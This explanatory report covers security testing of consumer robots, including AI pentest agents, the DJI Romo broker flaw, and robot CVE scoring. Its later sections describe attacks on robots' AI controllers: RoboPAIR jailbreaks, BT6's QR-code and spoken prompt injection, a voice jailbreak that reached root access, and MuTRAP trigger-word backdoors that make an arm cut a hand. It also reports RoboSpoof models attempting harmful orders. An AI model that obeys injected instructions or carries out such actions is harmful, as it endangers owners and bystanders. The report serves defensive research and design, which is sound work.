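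The time saving is harder to assess. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI took about 7 hours for the three robots, or roughly 3 hours if three agents worked in parallel. They estimate that human experts would need 33 hours, but don't explain how they arrived at that figure. They say that these times are approximate, cover active analysis only and are not controlled measurements. CAI also validated only most of the flaws in the 7 hours.

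The only comparison with actual human work is for the exoskeleton, where an independent, human-led assessment took about 5 hours and produced similar results. If the other two robots had also taken people 5 hours each, the total would have been 15 hours, and CAI would have been about twice as fast instead of nearly five times. The mower's longer chain of flaws could well have taken more than 5 hours, so the true speedup may lie between those figures. Neither 15 nor 33 hours fits the paper's statement that such flaws would previously have required "months of specialized security research".

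Alias Robotics makes CAI and so gains from a dramatic result, but it discloses most of the study's weaknesses in the paper's notes and limitations. The summaries that people are more likely to read mostly omit them.

### How autonomous the agent was

The paper says in some places that CAI discovered the flaws autonomously. Elsewhere it says that CAI "helped identify" them and that people guided the process, stepping in when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud servers. It does not record how often they stepped in or what would have happened if they hadn't, so readers can't tell whether the operators mostly watched or repeatedly corrected the agent.

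Mayoral-Vilches had already criticised this use of the word. In a 2025 essay on automation and autonomy, Mayoral-Vilches set out six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars:

- **Levels 0 and 1:** a person makes every decision, with no tools or with simple ones.
- **Level 2:** a language model suggests a plan, and a person carries it out.
- **Level 3:** the system scans and attacks by itself in well-defined situations.
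- **Level 4:** it also proposes fixes, with little human help.
- **Level 5:** it needs no human at all, which no system had achieved.

The essay places CAI near level 4 and calls it "semi-autonomous" in practice. It argues that a system is not fully autonomous if a person can veto its decisions, even when that person only reviews the results afterwards. Its example is XBOW, a commercial agent that reached the top of a public leaderboard for finding flaws. XBOW's maker advertised it as needing no human input, but company staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. By the essay's standard, the tests of the three consumer robots were also semi-autonomous.

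Calling an agent autonomous affects how people use it. A manufacturer that believes the label may let the agent run unattended against a live server, or treat an empty report as proof that a robot is safe. The essay warns that organisations may cut human oversight when they most need it. The warning is fair. It comes from someone whose company sells such a tool, and it also applies to that company's later papers.

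### The DJI Romo

A hobby project uncovered the best-known robot flaw of 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, wanted to use a PlayStation controller to drive his Romo, the first robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to work out how DJI's app communicated with the company's servers, and built his own app, which logged in with the digital token that proved he owned his vacuum.

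DJI's message broker accepted the token and sent Azdoufal data from about 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. The broker had checked who he was but not which robots he was allowed to see. According to DroneXL (2026), it had no permissions for individual message channels, so any logged-in device could subscribe to all of them. Azdoufal said he could watch and listen through the vacuums' cameras and microphones, drive them, and see floor plans of their owners' homes. He said he had tested the remote control and live video with a friend.

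A reporter from The Verge suspected that the AI had invented the robots and tested Azdoufal's access, according to Digitpatrox's copy of the article, *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed*. A colleague who had been reviewing a Romo supplied its serial number. Using only that number, Azdoufal, who was in another country, correctly reported that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and then produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. In nine minutes, his laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices and collected more than 100,000 messages. He had access to more than 10,000 devices, including portable power stations that used the same servers.

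That demonstration took place on Tuesday 10 February 2026. About half an hour earlier, DJI had told The Verge that it had fixed the problem the previous week, although the fix was only partial. Azdoufal could no longer drive the colleague's vacuum or use its camera, but thousands of robots were still sending him their data. By the next morning he could not reach any of them, including his own.

DJI later gave a different account, saying that an internal review found the flaw in late January, before any outsider reported it, and that work on a fix began immediately. A first patch on 8 February did not reach every server, and a second on 10 February covered the rest. Owners did not have to do anything. According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, two independent researchers later reported the same flaw through its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting vulnerabilities.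 Azdoufal doesn't believe that DJI found the flaw first. No public evidence settles the question, although a January discovery would fit with a first patch on 8 February.

The company also described access to live video as a "theoretical potential", which is hard to reconcile with what Azdoufal said he had done with a friend. It said nearly all the activity it traced came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". In the later post, DJI wrote that it had found no evidence of data misuse. Both statements could be true, since an intruder can watch a video feed without leaving evidence of what they did with it.

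DJI stressed that the vacuums had always encrypted their connections to the server. Encryption would have stopped someone from reading the traffic on its way there, but Azdoufal was reading it from the server as a logged-in user. The Romo also held three security certifications, which had not prevented the problem.

Some flaws remained after the two patches. One let Azdoufal watch his own vacuum's video without entering its security PIN, and The Verge considered another too serious to describe. On 17 February, DroneXL reported that at least one was still unpatched and that DJI had promised a fix within weeks. DJI patched the PIN flaw by late February and said a broader upgrade was under way.

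DJI also paid $30,000 to a researcher it did not name. Azdoufal shared an email offering him that amount for one of his discoveries, but DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* notes that the company did not say which one. By March, DroneXL had reported that DJI confirmed the payment. In 2017, DJI had offered the same sum to Kevin Finisterre, later a co-author of the G1 research, who had found that exposed keys gave access to customers' passport scans and flight logs. According to DroneXL, DJI then sent him a contract that lawyers considered unsignable and threatened him with legal action. The recent payment suggests that DJI has become more tolerant of outside researchers, since Azdoufal had published his discoveries as he made them, without giving the company the usual time to respond.

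### Whether AI lowers the skill needed

Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, sees the Romo case as a sign that people with less technical knowledge can now find and exploit flaws. The case supports a narrower version of that claim. Azdoufal said he was not a security professional, and Claude Code did work that would otherwise have required experience in reverse-engineering an app's communications. But he worked in AI, and some reports call him a software engineer. He understood what the token was for and recognised what the server was sending him. Claude Code was not looking for a flaw, and once his app connected, exploiting the flaw required very little further work.

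The tests of the three consumer robots cannot show what a beginner could do, because experienced robot hackers took part, including Laflamme, who later published the G1 attack, and Apa, who had broken into Universal Robots' arms in 2017. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) comes closer to showing this. A computer science student with about six years of IT work experience but almost no security training used CAI on five puzzles from Austria's national hacking competition. The researchers compared her results with those of people who had tried the same puzzles and answered a survey.

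She solved four of the five puzzles, two of them faster than the survey's average solver and one slightly slower. The fourth took her 7 hours and 19 attempts, compared with averages of 1.8 hours and about four attempts, partly because CAI could not operate a debugging program correctly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She gave up on the fifth after 10 hours.

The study tested only one person, who was also one of the paper's two authors, and the comparison groups ranged from 4 to 18 people who reported their own times. Alias Robotics gave the researchers early access and support. The study mostly used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, which are much less capable than current ones, so a student repeating it today would probably do better. Still, it suggests that an agent can help someone with general computer skills make substantial progress in an unfamiliar field, though with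 many failed attempts, which a criminal might not mind.

Robots are a harder test than puzzles, and CAI's earlier results on them were poor. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), the company's own set of tests, included 27 challenges on industrial arms and warehouse vehicles. The agent solved 6 (22%), mostly simpler ones such as default passwords. In the study five months later, CAI did very well on three consumer robots. The models may have improved in between, but the consumer robots were also much easier targets because they lacked basic authentication.

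Other studies from 2026 mostly use simulations. Somma and colleagues, one of whom works for Alias Robotics, built a model of a factory network with programs standing in for the robots. Their agents had to find the machines, identify the one coordinating the others, list its message channels and read a message. The agents succeeded in all five runs, but reading the message required no break-in because it came from a simulated robot using ROS 1, the older version of ROS, which has no built-in authentication. In *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had agents attack internet-connected systems in ten scenarios. The targets ran software that its makers had deliberately left vulnerable for training.

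The strongest evidence on difficult targets comes from Bajaj and colleagues, who tested real software with general-purpose models. They found about 200 separate crashes in Linux, and more than 20 of the bugs behind them have received CVE numbers. One of these bugs had gone undetected through four years of automated testing and expert review. The agent helped to find it and worked out its cause in several hours. The agent then tried to turn the bug into a working attack, but spent two days failing to get past one of Linux's defences, until a human expert found a way round it using an unrelated part of the networking code. After that, the agent completed most of the attack. More capable models were available by the time the paper appeared, so this obstacle may already be smaller.

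The team's firmware findings are confidential while manufacturers fix the flaws, so outsiders can't yet check how serious they are. But the Linux work shows that agents can find subtle flaws as well as missing passwords. Finding the flaws in the published robot tests hardly required that ability. IOActive points out that the three consumer robots had the same basic kinds of flaw as those it examined in 2017. AI made these flaws faster to find and reduced the specialist knowledge required, but a competent tester could have found many of them in an afternoon without it.

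### Testing before release

A manufacturer can run the same agents before it sells the robot, and should get better results than an attacker. Bajaj and colleagues had to reconstruct readable code from compiled Windows programs, and found that agents raised fewer false alarms when the reconstruction included meaningful names and correct data types. A manufacturer has the original code, which already includes these. It also has design documents, spare robots and a test server where tests can't accidentally move a customer's robot.

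Much of the testing can happen before the robot is complete. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes agents that look for flaws in a root of trust, the hardware or fixed code that checks all other software and is trusted without being checked itself. Flaws there can be very hard to repair after sale. For each suspected flaw, the agents write a test that runs in the project's own simulated environment. If the test demonstrates the flaw, engineers have repeatable evidence and can rerun the test on every later version to check that the flaw hasn't come back.

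A fairly simple test would have revealed the Romo's flaw. Two employees each register a vacuum on a test server, and an agent logged in as the first employee tries to read from or control the second employee's vacuum. Any success indicates a flaw. The manufacturer should repeat the test on every server after each repair, since DJI's first patch missed some servers. A similar check with two mowers would have revealed that Hookii's robots shared a login.

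Sorting through the agents' reports takes the most effort. In about 25 web applications, the agents that Bajaj and colleagues used reported more than 200 flaws, each with a demonstration attack. A second round of agents cut the list by half, and people checked the rest by hand. Many of those were false alarms too, even though the demonstrations had run successfully. Some attacks worked only in the test environment, and others broke a rule that the application did not have. In one case, an agent reported that one user could see another's data, when the application was meant to allow this. A robot manufacturer will have similar cases, such as a family that shares a robot vacuum, and only someone who knows the product can say which access is intended.

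Agents can also test a protection by attacking the robot with and without it. *Certifying Ghosts* did this with Alias Robotics' defensive product, the Robot Immune System. The product cut the share of objectives that the company's attacking agent completed from 79% to 14% on a Unitree G1 and from 75% to 8% on a Hookii mower. Alias Robotics made both the agent and the defence and chose the objectives, so a buyer should want to see the result repeated with someone else's agent. The method is sound, and a manufacturer could use it to compare cheaper measures, such as closing the mower's debugging service.

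## Testing the AI that controls the robot

The flaws in Hookii's mower and DJI's Romo were ordinary software mistakes that the manufacturers could fix by adding a check. Many newer robots also use an AI model to decide what to do. Someone can talk or trick the model into a harmful movement even when all the other software works as designed, so testers have to examine the model's decisions as well as the software.

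### From words and images to movement

Many robots use a language model as a planner. If someone asks for coffee, the model writes a list of steps, such as walking to the kitchen and picking up a cup. *ProgPrompt* (2022) describes an early system in which the model wrote a short program and an interpreter ran each action on a simulated or real robot, checking the surroundings as it went. The best version succeeded in 40% of attempts at household tasks in a simulator.

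A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the next small movement of an arm or leg, without first writing a plan. Developers train it on recordings of robots at work, so it learns which movements usually follow a given view and instruction.

Conventional software separates instructions from data, so a program that reads a label through a camera won't carry out instructions written on it unless a programmer made a mistake. A language model receives its owner's request and the words on a nearby poster as parts of one input, and its developers trained it to follow instructions. Only a tendency learned in training leads it to follow the owner's instructions rather than the poster's. The manufacturer therefore has no faulty line of code to correct, and requiring a password won't prevent an attack made by holding up a sign.

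Attackers can exploit the AI that controls a robot in three ways. A user can persuade the model to do something it should refuse. A stranger can use prompt injection, which means putting instructions where the robot will see or hear them. Someone can also plant a backdoor during training, so that a secret trigger sets off harmful behaviour later.

### Harmful orders from a user

To misuse a robot, a person needs only permission to give it orders. If the model refuses, the user can try a jailbreak, a way of wording the request that gets round the model's safety training. In 2024, University of Pennsylvania researchers used RoboPAIR to show that this works on robots. One language model wrote the jailbreaks, and another judged whether the robot could physically carry out the requests. Robey's *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* reports that RoboPAIR succeeded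 against a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and a Unitree Go2, systems that are now two years old. The researchers had the full code of the self-driving model but could only exchange messages with the Go2, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*.

A study called RoboSpoof tested much newer models. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, an article for a Russian security news site, describes how researchers put five of them in control of a real robot with two arms and three cameras: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The robot received five orders that it should have refused. They included stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster, and serving someone a drink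 from a bleach bottle. The researchers gave the same orders under three conditions:

| What the cameras showed | Harmful orders attempted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The normal view | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| The same view, blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Harmless objects edited over the dangerous ones | 291 of 300 | 97% |

In cases of plain misuse, the models went ahead 27% of the time, even though they could see what they were handling and nobody used a clever jailbreak.

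The edited images test how a model responds to false information. A model that sees a bottle of juice and pours from it is acting sensibly on what it sees, and training it to refuse harmful orders won't change that. An attacker would also need to control the camera feed, which usually requires a conventional security breach, although sticking a false label on a real bottle might have the same effect.

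The results with blurred images are the most worrying. The models could no longer tell what was in front of them, yet four of the five still attempted 97% to 100% of the harmful orders. Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45%. A dirty lens or poor light could have a similar effect to blurring, with no attacker involved. With edited images, Gemini 4 Argon attempted 85% of the harmful orders. If each model had the same number of trials, the totals imply that the other four refused none.

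These figures measure decisions rather than injuries. The bottles were empty and the electrical socket had no power. A separate AI model judged whether the robot had attempted each task, and nobody checked where the objects ended up. The researchers recommend making robots stop when they can't see well enough, even if the user insists, but Antipov reports no test of such a rule.

### Instructions in the surroundings

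Someone who is not a user can carry out prompt injection by putting instructions where the robot's camera or microphone will pick them up. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes research led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie in which misleading text on signs and other objects hijacked the decisions of autonomous systems. Much of the wider evidence comes from simulators. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of published attacks, lists one study that hijacked real robots with a piece of paper, but several of its other entries were tested only in simulation.

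At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated what it called "kinetic prompt injection" on a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team used two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model and attacked only through the robot's own camera and microphone, without stealing a login or altering firmware. The team compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after each signal. In one test, phrases spoken nearby made the robot more aggressive. In another, a QR code contained instructions to find a person in certain clothing, run up and jump.

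BT6 sorted the failures into three classes:

- The robot moves in a way that goes against its task or its safety rules.
- The attacker's instructions displace the operator as the source of commands.
- The robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later orders because of what it heard or saw earlier.

The last of these is especially dangerous because an owner who shouts "stop" may get no response. A robot therefore needs a stop control that doesn't go through the model.

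The demonstration relied on the model following instructions from its surroundings. Unitree's design probably increased the potential harm, since a command could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance. BT6 also concluded that certain combinations of assigned roles could disable object detection. The team found conventional flaws in the Go2's wireless updates, its handling of location data and its radio links, but the camera and microphone attacks did not need them. The work shows that the attack can succeed on a real robot, but Antipov gives no success rates and describes no tested defence.

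### The Shanghai demonstration

Researchers hijacked robots by voice at GEEKCon in Shanghai in late 2025. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a Unitree G1 hitting a mannequin over the head after a single spoken command. According to the report, the researchers had gained access to the robot's operating system and taken control of its motors, so the attack apparently involved more than prompt injection.

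The researchers came from Darknavy, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist (2025), a technology blog, traces the attack to a flaw in the robot's built-in AI agent. The team's summary of a later talk, published by the organisers, CCC, describes what is probably the same attack in more detail. One spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the agent, which the team then used to run programs with root access. In Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, a Darknavy researcher describes taking control remotely, then bypassing the official controller to drive the motors directly. During a demonstration for Yicai's reporter, a Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller after about a minute and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

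The attack in Shanghai therefore seems to have combined a weakness in the model with a conventional software flaw. The model accepted a sentence it should have refused, and the software around it let an agent that talks to strangers obtain root access. Better training might have blocked that sentence, but removing the agent's route to root access would have limited the damage from any sentence the model wrongly accepted.

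The same team also showed that an attacker can make a robot respond to a secret word without tricking its AI. At a hacker congress in Hamburg that December, a G1 with altered firmware punched a dummy when someone gave a codeword, according to heise online's *39C3*.

### Backdoors planted in training

To use a backdoor in an AI model, an attacker must first influence the model's training, then make sure that the trigger reaches the robot. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack at Binghamton University in New York State. IROS 2026, a major robotics conference, accepted the paper.

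The attack exploits a common way of adapting a general language model to a robot. The model often runs on another company's server, where the robot's manufacturer can't retrain it. The manufacturer can instead train a soft prompt, a short series of numbers that the robot sends with every request to steer the model towards the robot's tasks. In MuTRAP, the attacker supplies the training data for the soft prompt or has access to the training itself. The model on the server is unchanged, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal the attack.

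The researchers used 5,000 examples of household tasks. For each trigger, which was a nonsense word, they copied a tenth of the examples, added the word to the requests, and replaced the correct plans with harmful ones. They then trained soft prompts for seven open models, with two triggers each. When a request contained a trigger, the attack scored between 97.3% and 100%. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of the output was free of the harmful steps.

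The scoring gives partial credit, which makes the first result look slightly stronger than it is. The harmful plan had three steps: find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. A plan with only the first two would still score 67%, even though a robot slicing vegetables would also take those steps. But even if every missing step in the lowest result was the cut, about 92% of the plans included the cut.

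An owner would probably not notice the backdoor in normal use. On six ordinary tasks in a simulator, the five models the team compared did slightly better on average with the backdoor than without it. The improvement is probably due to chance, but the result means testing a robot on its usual chores won't reveal the backdoor.

Using several triggers also makes the backdoor harder to detect. Many detection methods look for one word with an unusually strong link to one output, and several triggers weaken that signal. When the team chose ten triggers by hand, unrelated words set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time. A program that chose the triggers mathematically cut this to 2.5%.

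The team also tested the attack on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. When ordered to serve an apple, with a trigger word added to the order, the arm cut the toy hand. The team reported no success rate for the arm. The language models were fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all the tasks were household tasks. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), at Purdue University, found that a backdoor in the stage where a model reasons in words does not reliably affect the commands that control the robot. A high score for harmful plans may therefore overstate how often a robot would carry them out.

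In VLAs, the trigger can be an object. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks* cites a 2025 attack called GoBA, which used objects such as a coffee mug as triggers and succeeded up to 97% of the time. It also cites BadVLA, a backdoor that survived later training of the model. VicOne sells robot security, and the 97% figure is GoBA's best result. With an everyday trigger, the attacker doesn't need access to the robot after training, because the owner may well put a mug in front of the camera. But the attacker can't control when the attack happens.

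### Filters, plan checks and hard limits

MuTRAP's authors tested no defence and left that to later work. The main options are to filter the instructions, check the plan before the robot moves, or limit the robot's movements with something outside the model. Since the experiments did not compare all three on the same attacks, the following table gives only a judgement based on how each one works:

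| Attack | Filtering instructions | Checking the plan | Limits outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user orders the robot to stab a doll | Works sometimes | Probably works | Little help, because a knife needs little force |
| A QR code sends a robot dog running at someone | Works only if the filter covers text in camera images | Probably works if the robot writes a plan first | Works if the model can't switch the limits off |
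| A trigger word makes a kitchen robot cut a hand | Probably fails, because the request looks harmless | Probably works | Helps only if the robot must keep blades away from people |
| A false label makes bleach look like juice | Fails | Fails if the checker relies on the same camera | Fails |

Filtering can mean using a separate program to screen requests, or training and instructing the model to refuse some of them. RoboSpoof gives a rough miss rate of 27% for the models' own refusals with a clear view, but no false-alarm rate, because all five orders were harmful. Designers also have to decide whose words the robot should act on. If the filter blocks every instruction that doesn't come from the owner, the robot may ignore a bystander who shouts that a child is in the way. If it lets warnings through, a stranger can stop the robot by shouting a false one.

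**Plan checking** happens after the model has produced a plan, so it can catch a harmful plan whatever caused it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) tested this using a second language model as a judge. The simplest version reads the whole plan and a description of the room at once. The full version removes irrelevant objects from the description, then judges one step at a time and records what has changed. This should help it catch harm spread over many steps, such as pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup, and much later using it to serve coffee.

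The team took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted 91 harmful behaviours that they had written by hand, sometimes separating the harmful steps with five or more innocent ones. Six language models then acted as judges. The paper reports precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of harmful plans that the judge caught). Converted into errors, the results for three of the models were:

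| Judge | Harmful plans missed, whole plan at once | Alarms that were false, whole plan at once | Harmful plans missed, step by step | Alarms that were false, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 3.7% | 14.4% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 4.5% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 31.1% |

For these judges, checking the plan step by step caught almost nothing extra and raised many more false alarms. They wrongly flagged single steps, such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. The other three judges did much worse when judging the whole plan at once, missing 21% (Llama 3.3), 47% (Mixtral) and 49% (Phi-4) of harmful plans. Going step by step improved their results substantially. All six models are now old, and a current one would probably do better.

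The paper doesn't report the share of harmless plans that the checker would stop, which is different from the share of alarms that were false. The difference matters in a real home, where almost every plan is harmless. If a checker wrongly stopped 5% of harmless plans and one plan in a thousand were malicious, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every malicious plan, and most owners would soon turn it off.

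Altaweel and colleagues did not test PROTEA on MuTRAP, although the two papers share several authors. A good judge would probably catch a plan as blatant as one that ends by cutting someone's hand. But the judge depends on an accurate description of the room, so it would approve serving bleach if the cameras had identified it as juice. It also needs a written plan, which a VLA may not produce. Other checkers use fixed logical rules instead of a language model, but experts have to write the rules, which often don't transfer to a new setting.

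**Hard limits** restrict the robot's movements without anyone having to work out their purpose. A separate program or circuit checks each movement command from the model against fixed limits on speed, force and the area the robot may not leave, and reduces or refuses any command that exceeds them. The check doesn't process text or speech, so an attacker's sign or spoken command can't affect it. Even if an attack makes the model command a sprint, the robot still moves at walking pace. A cap of 0.5 metres per second on the 50 kg robot dog in Sabouri's example would cut its kinetic energy from 225 joules to about 6, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed.

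A limit that runs outside the model also has to be outside the model's control. The Go2's obstacle avoidance was a separate function, but a command could switch it off, so an attacker who controlled the AI might have been able to disable it first. Root access causes the same problem for any limit enforced on the compromised computer, as in Shanghai. Some designs therefore put limits in a separate hardware safety controller. The limit also needs measurements that the attacker can't easily fake, so joint sensors are better than the camera that the attacker is already exploiting.

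Hard limits also cause false alarms, because a robot that can never move fast or press hard will fail at some useful jobs. RoboSpoof, MuTRAP and PROTEA did not measure how often this happens, and the right rate would depend on the job. Limits can also miss harm, since a robot can serve bleach while moving slowly and gently inside its permitted area. Bao and colleagues showed that a filter that checks only the present moment can let a robot move into a position it cannot safely leave.

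Hard limits are much easier to test than a model. Nobody can try every sentence or sign that might fool a language model, so a good result covers only the attacks the testers thought of. To test a speed limit, engineers can leave the model out, send commands that exceed the limit straight to the program that enforces it, and measure what the motors do.

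## Scoring a flaw and reporting it

A tester who finds a flaw in someone else's robot can rarely repair it, because only the manufacturer can change the firmware of a whole fleet. Most testers therefore use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the manufacturer first and publish once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The manufacturer gets time to repair the flaw before attackers hear of it, but the deadline discourages it from putting the work off.

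### What a reporter does

1. Confirm the flaw on a robot that belongs to the tester, and keep a log that would let the manufacturer repeat the result.
2. Record which models and firmware versions the tests covered. List separately any models that only seem likely to share the flaw.
3. Score the flaw, usually with CVSS, and state the choices behind the number. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the official specification from the US non-profit that owns CVSS, requires both.
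4. Find someone at the manufacturer who handles security. If nobody answers, an outside coordinator may have better contacts.
5. Agree on a deadline for publication. Ninety days is common, and Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* commits the company to that period for new flaws.
6. Get a CVE number from an organisation authorised to issue them.
7. Publish enough for owners to protect themselves: which robots have the flaw, what an attacker could do, and what to switch off until a fix arrives.

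The order of assigning a CVE number and fixing the flaw can vary. VicOne's robot research group, LAB R7, issues CVE numbers, and under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* it does so before the fix, so that everyone working on the repair can refer to the flaw by the same number. The policy follows ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard for disclosure, but excludes products marked as end-of-life. Robots can stay in use long after that, so someone who finds a flaw in an old one may have to look elsewhere for a number.

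### Four catalogue entries for one attack

UniPwn, an attack published in September 2025, works on Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. It is the Bluetooth attack that gives anyone in range root access through the Wi-Fi setup. The attack combines three mistakes, which have four CVE entries because the unchecked input reaches the operating system by two separate routes. BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots* gives the CVSS score of each:

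| Mistake | Missing control | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot used the same encryption key | A separate key for each robot | 5.0 |
| The robot accepted anyone who sent one fixed word | Real authentication | 4.7 |
| The robot treated parts of the network name or password as commands | Input checking, and a setup program without root access | 7.3 and 8.2, one for each route |

Individually, the first two look moderate. But AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the advisory for the entry scored 7.3, says that properly fixing the shared key would also block that attack. (AHA!, short for Austin Hackers Anonymous, can issue CVE numbers.) A manufacturer that repaired flaws strictly in order of score would therefore leave one of the most useful repairs until near the end. Fixing the key alone would not be enough, because a legitimate user could still gain root access.

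Recording the affected versions was also difficult. AHA! tested Go2 firmware up to version 1.1.8 and G1 firmware up to 1.4.4. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose data GCVE (2025) reproduces in a European catalogue, lists the B2 and H1 with the same two numbers, presumably because their firmware is closely related. The entry scored 8.2 gives a date, 20 September 2025, instead of a version. An owner could easily mistake any of these limits for the last firmware with the flaw, but AHA!'s numbers were only the last versions it had tested.

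### From first contact to publication

Andreas Makris found the unchecked input on 14 April 2025, and Konstantin Severov had a working attack 11 days later. Kevin Finisterre then started the contact with Unitree. Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*, published a log of what followed. The table adds later events from AHA! and IEEE RAS:

| Date in 2025 | Day | Event |
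|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 0 | Finisterre contacts Unitree through LinkedIn, GitHub and 13 email addresses, including sales and human resources. Unitree mentions a possible bounty programme. |
| 28–29 May | 14–15 | Unitree creates an email address for security reports. |
| 8 June | 25 | Unitree points to a patch for its older Go1 robot. |
| 26 June | 43 | Unitree asks for more time. |
| 20 July | 67 | Unitree acknowledges known flaws in the G1 and says that fixes could take "quarters or years". |
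| 20 September | 129 | The researchers publish the flaws and a working attack. |
| 26 September | 135 | The CVE entries for the unchecked input appear. |
| 29 September | 138 | Unitree says that it has completed most of the fixes. |
| 7 October | 146 | AHA! confirms that recent updates do not fix the flaw in its entry. |

A 90-day deadline would have ended on 12 August, and the researchers waited another 39 days before publishing. However, Makris had already posted the shared encryption keys on X in July, less than 80 days after the first contact. The log also doesn't record when, or whether, the researchers gave Unitree a full technical description, which is the point from which a deadline normally runs. Much of the correspondence concerned other matters, such as a loan robot and Unitree's use of open-source code from MIT.

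The log gives only the researchers' side, and the text around it is inconsistent. The researchers say that Unitree provided no acknowledgement or timetable for repairs, although the log records a rough version of both on 20 July. They also say they "are working with Unitree", although by their own account the company had stopped writing in July. The exchange still reflects poorly on Unitree, which had no address for security reports until two weeks in and turned down both an in-person demonstration and a request to lend the researchers a robot.

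Unitree answered publicly nine days after publication, in a statement that PC Gamer's *Horrible news* quotes at length. The company said that "some users" had discovered flaws, that it had "immediately" begun work, and that owners would receive updates "in the near future", and it thanked people for helping to identify the flaws. "Immediately" is hard to reconcile with the email of 20 July, unless the company was counting from publication. AHA!'s finding on 7 October doesn't prove the rest of the statement false, since Unitree hadn't said that the updates were already out. But nearly five months after the first contact, owners still had vulnerable robots.

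Unitree also said that its robots work offline by default, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Staying offline protects a robot from attacks over the internet but not from UniPwn, which needs only Bluetooth.

### How the score comes to 7.3

CVSS 3.1 turns eight choices into a number. For CVE-2025-35027, the entry that AHA! issued, the choices were:

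| Metric | Published choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where must the attacker be? | Adjacent, which includes Bluetooth range | 0.62 |
| Attack complexity: are there special obstacles? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required: does the attacker need a login? | Low, meaning an ordinary user's | 0.62 |
| User interaction: must someone else do something? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope: does the harm extend beyond the vulnerable component? | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
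| Confidentiality: can the attacker read data? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity: can the attacker change data or programs? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability: can the attacker stop it working? | None | 0 |

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation. The first four weights give a score for how easy the attack is, and the last three give a score for the damage:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.07

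Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)] = 5.18

The sum is 7.25. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 7.3.

Two of the eight choices are doubtful. AHA! itself calls the login requirement "somewhat misleading", because anyone can get past the login with the shared key. Under FIRST's guidance for the newer CVSS 4.0, scorers should usually record that no privileges are required when a product has built-in credentials. Changing that choice raises its weight from 0.62 to 0.85.

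The "none" rating for availability is even harder to defend. An attacker with root access can switch the robot off. Makris told IEEE Spectrum, in an article carried by IEEE RAS, that the published demonstration rebooted the robot. He also warned that an attacker could stop it from installing new firmware.

| Version of the score | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.07 | 5.18 | 7.3 |
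| No login needed | 2.84 | 5.18 | 8.1 |
| No login needed, and the attacker can stop the robot | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |

All three fall within the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9), so the label would stay the the same, but an owner with a long list of flaws might repair them in a different order.

MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, scored almost the same flaw differently. Its entry covers the second route for the unchecked input and, in GCVE's copy, differs from AHA!'s scoring on five of the eight metrics. MITRE recorded that the attack needs no login and causes a high loss of availability, but also that it has high complexity and causes only a low loss of confidentiality, which is strange for an attack that gives root access. The resulting score was 8.2.

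CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, separately judged whether an attacker could automate each attack. It answered yes for MITRE's entry and, four days later, no for AHA!'s. Since the researchers describe both routes as parts of a wormable attack, "yes" seems the better answer for both.

### Adding injury to the score

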